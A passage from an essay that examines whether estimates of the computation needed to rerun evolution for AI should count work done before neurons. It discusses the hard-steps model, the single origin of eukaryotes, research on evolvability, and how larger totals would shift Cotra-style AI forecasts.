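The second row covers only steps before neurons, and gives a 92% probability that fewer than one planet in a trillion completes them. Much of this comes from the prior, which already put the probability at 49%. The dates of the steps are strong evidence against fast ones, which would probably have happened sooner. But the dates can't be used to distinguish a step that normally takes a trillion years from one that takes a billion times longer, so the result for very slow steps depends on how slow a step can be under the prior.

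Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend their upper limit by pointing out that if a transition needs a particular combination of many independent changes, each extra change can halve its rate. They also calculate what would reverse their conclusion. In a model whose steps are life, eukaryotes and intelligence, success rates above 1% would get half the probability only if the upper limit on each step's expected time were about 16 billion years or less. They consider a limit that low unrealistic.

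The estimates also depend on which transitions are counted and how they are dated. The ancestor of all living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually, so sex may not be a separate step. If it isn't, the first row is the better guide. When the team allowed for uncertainty in the dates of life and eukaryotes, the probability of a success rate above 1% rose from 4% to 16%. The probability of a rate above 1 in 1e12 doubled to 54%, which makes N about as likely to be below a trillion as above it.

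According to a letter in Inference, the reviewer Charles Lineweaver seems to accept that humans were unlikely to evolve on Earth by now, but argues that life on other planets may not go through the same transitions. This would help a simulated rerun of evolution, which could succeed by some easier route. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if much easier routes existed, we would probably find one in our own history.

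### Waiting for the environment

Carter started from the fact that he could think of no reason why intelligence should arrive late if it was easy to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, arguing that Earth could not have supported intelligence for most of its history. The table lists the five steps they found most often in eight publications on the model, with the conditions that might explain their timing.

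| Candidate hard step | Publications listing it | Possible reason for its timing |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 | Needed oceans and an end to sterilising meteorite impacts |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 | May have needed cooler seas, or more land and fresh water |
| Eukaryotes | 6 | Needed 0.001% to 0.4% of today's oxygen |
| Many-celled animals | 4 | Needed oxygen, perhaps 0.1% to 1% of today's level |
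| *Homo sapiens* | 8 | Needs 53% to 59% of today's oxygen |

On their account, the air has had enough oxygen for people only in about the last 9% of Earth's history. Humans evolved late because the conditions came late, and each step may have been likely once it was possible.

If they are right, N could be close to 1 and the tallies would need no correction for luck. Earth's total might be too high, since a simulation could start with oxygen already in the air and skip the time it took to build up.

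However, the oxygen came from photosynthesis, which is one of the candidate hard steps. If that step was improbable, few planets would ever reach the conditions for the later ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested a version of the oxygen argument, in which the last two transitions were impossible until there was enough oxygen and intelligence also required vertebrates on land. Faster rates became more plausible, but there was still a more than 60% probability that success rates were below one in a trillion. That result again depends on a prior that allows extremely slow steps. Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

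Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two explanations. Photosynthesis began perhaps 500 million years before oxygen built up in the air, and eukaryotes then took over a billion years to diversify and help transform the planet. Watson adds these delays, Δ, to the formula for the last step:

average time of last step = (n × habitable lifetime + Δ) ÷ (n + 1)

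If Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years, humans arrived 80% of the way through that period, and there were no delays, the timing best fits four hard steps. If slow environmental change caused 1.5 billion years of delay, the best fit falls to between two and three. One of these is the origin of humans, and Watson suggests photosynthesis and eukaryotes for the others.

Astronomers may be able to test this. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, Watson expects them to find almost no planets with oxygen-rich air like ours. If no step is hard, most planets where life begins should eventually have oxygen, provided they stay habitable long enough. Oxygen can also form without life, but finding it together with a gas such as methane would be strong evidence of a thriving biosphere.

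### Did eukaryotes arise only once?

All living eukaryotes descend from a single ancestor, which formed when an archaeon and at least one bacterium merged. One bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, the parts of the cell that use oxygen to release energy. Bacteria and archaea have had billions of years and enormous populations in which to produce another such cell, but no second lineage is known. This is the main reason for thinking the step was improbable.

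There are also biological reasons to think the origin of eukaryotes was improbable. Living eukaryotes swallow other cells using complex machinery that only eukaryotes have, so it is unclear how the first host acquired its bacterium. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that stretches of the bacterium's DNA would probably have spread into the host's genes and disrupted its proteins. The host would have had to evolve defences before its small population died out. But biologists don't agree on how eukaryotes arose, and a step can look improbable simply because nobody has worked out how it happened.

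A single surviving lineage could also have other explanations. Suppose a new kind of eukaryote arose every 500 million years on average once there was enough oxygen. Over the last 2.2 billion years, there would have been about four. Mills and colleagues suggest two ways in which the others could be missing:

- **They died out.** Most small lineages leave no trace. Algae and plants get their chloroplasts from a bacterium that an early eukaryote took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this as a unique event. Then they recognised that the amoeba *Paulinella* had acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that it had happened twice.
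- **The first eukaryotes got in the way.** Once they occupied the available ways of life, newcomers might have had no chance to establish themselves. Some biologists doubt this explanation, and Booth and Doolittle called the idea that eukaryotes outcompeted similar lineages to extinction "ecologically naive".

The timing doesn't show which of these possibilities is right. Watson notes that eukaryotes appeared fairly soon after oxygen did, which might mean that they were almost inevitable by then. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if eukaryotes had appeared 3 billion years ago, the expected time for them to evolve could still be over a trillion years. Finding that eukaryotes had a second, independent origin would rule out extreme improbability. Repeated origins have already ruled it out for multicellular life, which evolved more than 40 times.

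The single origin of eukaryotes therefore shows that they did not evolve so easily that many separate origins left descendants alive today. Evolving them could still be a step that most planets with oxygen would complete, or one that almost none would.

### What octopuses and crows can show

Evidence of repeated evolution is much better for animal intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans, crows and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses and crows then evolved good memories and tool use independently of our lineage. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in separate lineages such as that of octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that evolution on Earth did not need extraordinary luck to get from that worm-like ancestor to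 this level of ability.

The argument has two gaps. A hard step could lie between the intelligence of a crow and that of a person, because nothing else on Earth has reached the human level. The three lineages could also have inherited something improbable from their common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. That ancestor, a worm, might likewise have had some obscure feature of its nerve cells that made large brains possible later.

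The worm also had neurons already. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited from it the results of every step before neurons, so comparing them cannot show whether those steps were likely.

### Erdil's adjustment for luck

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil tried to estimate the correction using Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, in which some civilisations spread rapidly through space. The model's median scenario has one such civilisation for every 1e20 planets and about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12 steps. Simulating 1e20 planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to a tally, but Erdil concluded that the adjustment was probably no more than six orders of magnitude.

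He reached the lower figure partly through a remark by John Schulman that running N separate computations and picking one is much less useful than running a single computation N times as long. On a real planet, every step has to happen before the star changes too much, whereas a simulation can save each success and run until the next one occurs.

Ahuja and Schmidt do not give Erdil's arithmetic, but the next table uses a simple calculation to show how large the saving could be if the steps are equally hard and one planet in 1e20 completes them all before its deadline.

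| Hard steps | Length of one continuous run, in habitable lifetimes of Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1e20 |
| 3 | 8e6 |
| 6 | 4e3 |
| 12 | 1e2 |

If there was only one hard step, a longer run doesn't reduce the total computation, which is still N times Earth's. With six hard steps, a longer run brings the total to less than four orders of magnitude above Earth's. The total would be higher if one step were much harder than the others.

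An adjustment of six orders of magnitude would raise Cotra's estimate from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP. But Erdil also argued that no adjustment may be needed. In his view, all the abilities relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, since our ancestors separated from those of gorillas. If hard steps are evenly spaced, the last one would have happened about 300 million years ago, so the evolution of those abilities would not have depended on luck.

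This reasoning is fragile because the steps are evenly spaced only on average, and individual steps can fall far from that pattern. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall show in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that the pattern can change further if catastrophes sometimes undo a step. All eight publications in the survey by Mills and colleagues also treat the origin of humans as a hard step, so at least one hard step would fall within Erdil's 10 million years.

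Still, he is right that luck matters only in the part of evolution that developers have to repeat. Shulman makes the same point in his slides about the early steps, which seem less relevant to AI because engineers already have computers and don't need to design many-celled bodies. Early luck might still matter if it shaped the design of neurons, since engineers might have to rediscover that design. Otherwise, the improbability of eukaryotes would make AI harder to develop only if developers had to evolve eukaryotes again.

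## Should the earlier work be added to the total?

AI developers don't have to repeat most of what evolution did before neurons, so a best guess at the computation they need can leave most of it out. But a safe upper bound has to include that work, because the first nervous systems may have inherited something that developers still lack, such as genomes that natural selection could easily improve. If computing keeps growing at recent rates, including the earlier work would add about 4 to 11 years to the estimated time until anyone could afford to rerun evolution. It would hardly change forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

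### Work that developers can skip

Shulman and Bostrom argue that only a small portion of natural selection on Earth favoured intelligence, and that developers can bypass much of the rest. Their example is the molecules that supply cells with energy. Evolving these may have taken a large part of all the selection in Earth's history, but developers don't need them because computers run on electricity.

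They also cite the AI researcher Shane Legg, who suggested in 2008 that people could repeat evolution's progress in much less time and with less computation. If the insights that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, then only animals with neurons count as relevant trials, which excludes all prokaryotes.

Another reason to count only neurons is that testing candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm. To measure a candidate's intelligence, developers would probably have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and acts, whereas copying its genome takes almost no computation. A bacterium's life tests how well it survives and divides, which developers have no reason to measure.

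Much natural selection did nothing for intelligence even after neurons appeared. Immune systems and parasites kept evolving against each other, and the same fatal mutations kept recurring. Greater intelligence could even be a disadvantage, because it can require more energy and a longer childhood, and an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to avoid such waste fairly easily. But this waste is a reason to reduce the estimate of neural computation too, so it doesn't justify treating the period before neurons differently.

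### What the first nervous systems inherited

Shulman and Bostrom mention in a note an opposing view from Eric Baum, who argued in 2004 that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems, because the organisation of the genome is a valuable representation for evolutionary search. A representation is the way a search encodes the things it tries, and it determines what a small change can do. For example, if one set of genes controls the length of all six of an insect's legs, a single mutation can lengthen them all. If each leg had its own genes, the same change would take six mutations, and an insect with one longer leg would probably walk worse.

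Baum very roughly estimated that 1e30 to 1e40 creatures have ever lived, and concluded that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, since a stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has 4^100, or 1.6e60, possible sequences, and the *E. coli* genome has 4.6 million letters. Evolution can have tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so the variants it tried must have been far better than random ones. Selection explains part of this, since each generation starts from the survivors of the last. Baum argues that the way genomes are organised also helped.

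If he is right, a step that looks easy may depend on a great deal of earlier work. The Conversation's *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2016) gives the example of the eye, which could evolve through small improvements. The article suggests that evolution had already found building blocks that made the problem look easy, though people usually conclude that a simple process was enough. The same could be true of neurons, since older cells already had most of the proteins that a synapse uses.

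*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the blogger meanderingmoose, makes a broader argument for inclusion. Counting neural operations makes sense when estimating what one lifetime of learning takes, because neural activity gradually improves the brain during a person's life. But evolution improves the DNA that specifies a newborn's brain, and what an animal learns doesn't directly improve that DNA. An animal's neurons affect evolution only through its survival and reproduction, as do its heart, gut and surroundings. The post concludes that neural computation has no "privileged position" and that a count of evolution's computation should include all of these influences.

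This describes natural evolution correctly, but developers can choose what to select for. If they score candidates on solving problems, a candidate's heart cannot affect its score, so they don't have to simulate one. Neural computation is then special, because it produces the behaviour they score. The argument also gives no clear place to stop counting, since the weather affects survival too.

### Can evolution improve its own search?

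In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Watson and Szathmáry suggest that natural selection can increase evolvability, a population's capacity to produce useful variation, by a process equivalent to learning. They present this as an opinion, based on mathematical links between evolution and learning such as the resemblance between evolving gene networks and Hebb's rule. If they are right, evolution before neurons may have made later evolution faster. A total that starts with neurons would then be lower because of that earlier evolution, but would omit the computation it took.

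Simulations show how this could happen. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in 2005 that changing goals can make evolved networks modular, with nearly separate parts. *Facilitated Variation* uses the same approach with simulated circuits, whose wiring is encoded in a string of bits. A circuit's fitness is the fraction of possible inputs for which it gives the right output. When the goal stays the same, the circuits evolve tangled designs even if the goal divides neatly into smaller problems. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains mathematically why changing goals that share the same smaller problems can produce modular designs and greatly speed up evolution.

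Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether a gene network could also become better at producing designs that selection had never favoured. Their simulation worked as follows:

1. Each organism has four body parts, such as front wings, and four traits control each part. Every part has two useful states, such as present and absent.
2. The genotype contains the starting activity of each gene and the strengths of the connections between genes. The network turns the starting activities into an adult pattern of traits.
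3. Fitness measures how closely the adult matches a target pattern. In some versions, the program subtracts a cost for the connections.
4. The program makes small random mutations and keeps those that increase fitness for the current target.
5. The target keeps switching between three patterns. These belong to a family of eight, all of which combine the same body parts in different ways.
6. After evolution, the team ran the network from 5,000 random sets of starting activities and recorded which adult patterns it produced.

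The outcome depended on how often the target changed and on whether connections had a cost.

| Condition | Patterns the evolved network produced |
|---|---|
| Target changed every 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the targets |
| Every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Every 40,000 generations | The three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
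| Every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the target | Mostly the targets, with new members somewhat more often |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that penalised strong connections | Similar to the result with noise |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favoured fewer connections | All eight members of the family |

Without noise or a penalty on connections, the network at first got better at producing both the three targets and the rest of the family. Later it kept improving on the targets but became worse at producing the others. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, in which a system memorises its examples instead of learning the general pattern. The penalty on connections prevented it by removing links between body parts that occurred together only by chance. When the team then fixed the connections and let only the starting activities evolve, the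 network with few connections also reached new targets faster.

*Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) reports a similar benefit on rugged fitness landscapes, where a population can get stuck because every small change lowers fitness, even though a better design exists further away. In the simulations, evolved gene networks helped populations escape by changing several traits together.

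These results weaken one of Shulman and Bostrom's points. They said natural selection is inefficient partly because it fails to use statistical similarities in the effects of different mutations. In the simulations, selection builds networks that use such similarities.

It is much harder to estimate how much computation this saved in nature. In the best case, the simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues reduced the possible variation from 16 bits to 4, or from 65,536 patterns to 16. A random search would then find a particular target about 4,000 times sooner. But natural selection doesn't try patterns at random, and the researchers built their targets from shared parts. They also had to choose a suitable penalty, because the network learned nothing useful when they set it too high.

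*Evolutionary Connectionism* extends the comparison between evolution and learning to ecosystems, and to transitions in which separate organisms become parts of a larger one. One such transition happened before neurons evolved, when cells merged to form the first eukaryotes. If this is right, gene networks were not the only way early evolution improved later search, but nobody has measured these other effects either.

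Developers already have tools with some of the same effects. Kouvaris and colleagues took the noise and connection costs from machine learning, where researchers routinely use them to prevent overfitting. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* found that networks evolved to solve logic problems formed separate modules in nearly every trial with a connection cost, and almost never without one. Another group reproduced the main result while optimising the layout of computer chips. Developers can add a connection cost by changing a few lines of code. The evidence on evolvability is therefore a good reason to think that early evolution helped later evolution, but a weaker reason to think that developers must repeat the early evolution.

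### What would developers still have to find?

Developers already have substitutes for many of the things that evolved before neurons, but some of these substitutes are much better than others.

| What evolved | What developers have instead | What they might still have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | Electricity | Nothing that affects intelligence |
| Ion channels | Transistors and simple model neurons | Any useful property of real neurons that the models lack |
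| Genetic code | Digital files that computers copy almost perfectly | An encoding in which small changes often help |
| Developmental gene networks | Short programs that build large neural networks | A starting structure that lets a system learn as well as a person |
| Evolvability | Training methods, noise and connection costs | A search that keeps improving all the way to general intelligence |

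Metabolism is the clearest case for exclusion, since none of its genes would help a computer think. Ion channels are nearly as clear a case, because model neurons don't need to move sodium or calcium. An early animal might have evolved some obscure feature of nerve cells that made large brains possible, but the success of artificial networks suggests that much intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on it.

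Developers have no use for the genetic code, the rules that match three letters of DNA to an amino acid. But evolution also needs an encoding that survives random changes. Most random changes to the text of an ordinary computer program stop it from working, while many mutations in DNA do little harm. The weights of a neural network also tolerate small changes, which is one reason developers can train them gradually. It is unknown whether this tolerance is enough for an evolutionary search to reach general intelligence, as Lin pointed out when she questioned whether Cotra's figure was an upper bound.

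Developers could avoid some of this problem by starting a rerun with an existing genome, such as that of *C. elegans*, so that they wouldn't have to simulate the billions of years of evolution that produced it. The simulation would then have to calculate how each mutation changes the worm, which may require detailed chemistry. An adult worm has about two million times the volume of an *E. coli* cell. At the level of detail of the 2026 whole-cell model, simulating 1e21 such worms for 1e16 seconds would take about 2e60 FLOP. Copying the genome would therefore avoid the early search but make the rest of the simulation take vastly more computation, unless developers found a way to predict the effects of mutations with little computation.

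Gene networks that control development matter because a genome is too small to describe a brain connection by connection. The human genome holds about 7.5e8 bytes and the brain has at least 1e14 synapses, or more than 100,000 for every byte. AI developers face the same problem and also use short descriptions, such as a program that repeats one kind of layer many times. People disagree about how much the evolved description contributes to intelligence. In Cotra's lifetime anchor, a newborn's brain is assumed to be nearly untrained, while in her evolution anchor, most of the work is assumed to have gone into producing that brain.

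We can therefore leave out metabolism and ion channels with some confidence. The other three affect how well a search works, and their share of early computation cannot be separated from the rest, because a bacterium's metabolism, signalling and genome all evolved through the same lives and deaths. Even a very small share could matter. After the corrections for life's power supply, cells that lived before neurons evolved performed about 3e45 to 3e47 FLOP. Developers who had to repeat only a thousandth of that would need 3e42 to 3e44 FLOP, or 30 to 3,000 times the neural tally.

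### Skipping some work does not show how much remains

*Bioanchors 2*, an essay about predicting when AI will match people, accepts that researchers have much less work to do than evolution had, but objects that nobody knows how much is left. It compares building an AI with designing a bacterium from scratch, one that grows, divides, repairs itself and evolves but has little in common with natural bacteria. The designers could ignore whatever is redundant, damaged or arbitrary in natural genomes, but they would still have to invent a great deal, and they couldn't tell in advance which parts they needed.

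Progress on such a project can also be misleading. In 2010, the J. Craig Venter Institute made a cell with a genome assembled from manufactured DNA. In 2016, it reduced the genome to the smallest of any self-replicating organism. These cells are alive, but the researchers had copied the genes from natural bacteria, so their success showed little about whether anyone could design a new set.

The essay also questions whether developers can easily replace natural selection with a test of their own. Evolution's test is complicated and takes a lot of computation, and poor substitutes may produce steady improvements without the larger advances. For example, researchers can use viruses to evolve particular proteins in the laboratory, which sometimes works better than human design, but they can't use the same method to make a whole new organism. Shulman and Bostrom are more optimistic because they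 think an artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, and that testing a candidate could take less computation than simulating an animal's whole life.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers that AI must be nearly finished because developers can skip metabolism. But it doesn't support adding the bacterial total, since the missing ideas could concern brains rather than cells, and the essay doesn't estimate how many FLOP they would require. The analogy is also imperfect, because developers train AI systems from random starting weights without copying the wiring of a brain, although the systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

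### What is the total for?

A best guess at the computation needed for human-level AI should leave out nearly all of the computation that came before neurons. Developers have adequate substitutes for much of it, and nobody expects them to simulate bacteria. Even the total for neurons alone is probably too high, because it includes so much selection for traits other than intelligence.

Cotra's 1e41 FLOP can serve as an upper bound only if developers can supply a starting network, and a way of varying it, that would evolve as readily as the first animals did. If that is uncertain, the bound should also include the 3e45 to 3e47 FLOP for earlier cells. Even that total would not be a strict bound, because it counts only signalling and gene regulation in those cells and assumes that Earth was not especially lucky.

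A literal rerun from the origin of life would take even more computation. It would have to include metabolism, the environment and the effects of mutations. Calculating each mutation's effect separately could alone add 1e51 to 1e52 FLOP. If early steps were improbable, the rerun might also need many attempts.

An upper bound this high seems too loose to be worth calculating if the purpose is to predict a date. Knowing that 1e47 FLOP would be enough doesn't help anyone decide whether 1e28 or 1e35 would be enough, and adding more of evolution's work only makes the bound looser. The bound is still informative for someone who doubts that any amount of computation could produce intelligence, but that person only needs to know that it is finite, and a precise figure would add little.

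### How much would forecasts change?

Cotra's forecast shows how little the anchor affected dates even in 2020. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises the growth she assumed:

- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it was a million times cheaper.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. For the evolution anchor, this would continue until the requirement had fallen to 0.001% of its 2020 level.
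- Spending on one training run would rise from about $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP.

By 2050, these changes would increase effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, by a factor of about 1e13. The largest training runs of 2020 took about 1e23 FLOP, so those of 2050 would be equivalent to about 1e36 FLOP. That is 5 orders of magnitude below the neural tally, 9 below a total of 1e45 and 11 below 1e47, so a larger evolutionary total would barely change Cotra's median date of about 2052.

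The effect on her forecast for the whole century is also small. If GDP grows by 3% a year, multiplying her limits gives about 2e40 FLOP of effective computation in 2100. This is close to the neural tally, and her evolution hypothesis gives roughly even odds of transformative AI by then. A total of 1e45 or 1e47 would make those odds much lower. But the hypothesis has a weight of only 10%, so it contributes about five percentage points to the overall probability, and a larger total could lower that probability by at most this amount.

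Effective computation has since grown much faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI. According to these data, the computation used in the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient, so effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold growth from both combined, because she thought algorithms would improve by about 30% a year instead of 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, a fairly easy task on which progress was slower than in the most advanced AI.

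Companies often don't publish how much computation their largest training runs use. If it grew 3.6 times a year from 1e23 FLOP in 2020, it would reach about 2e26 FLOP in 2026. The next table compares this estimate with the three totals. The dates come from extending each growth rate from 2020, without accounting for limits on money, chips or electricity.

| Total (FLOP) | Multiple of the estimated largest run in 2026 | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
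|---|---|---|---|
| 1e41 | 5e14 | 2052 | 2037 |
| 1e45 | 5e18 | 2060 | 2041 |
| 1e47 | 5e20 | 2063 | 2043 |

Each extra order of magnitude delays the date by about one year at the faster rate and nearly two at the slower one. The slower rate is probably the better guide to a rerun of evolution, because the recent gains in algorithms come from training AI models and wouldn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate animals or bacteria. Either rate would also have to continue for decades, but spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

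In current forecasts, human-level AI requires far less computation than any of these totals. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the model's date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. If effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 each year, it would reach about 2e33 FLOP in 2030, nearly eight orders of magnitude below the neural tally. AI systems can already complete many tasks that take people hours, which is more direct evidence about how much training is needed for intelligence than any count of worms or bacteria.

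The evolutionary total would matter again if current methods stopped improving well short of human ability. People might then ask whether enough computing power could produce intelligence by brute force. If growth in computing also slowed, it might eventually be possible to perform 1e41 FLOP but never 1e47.
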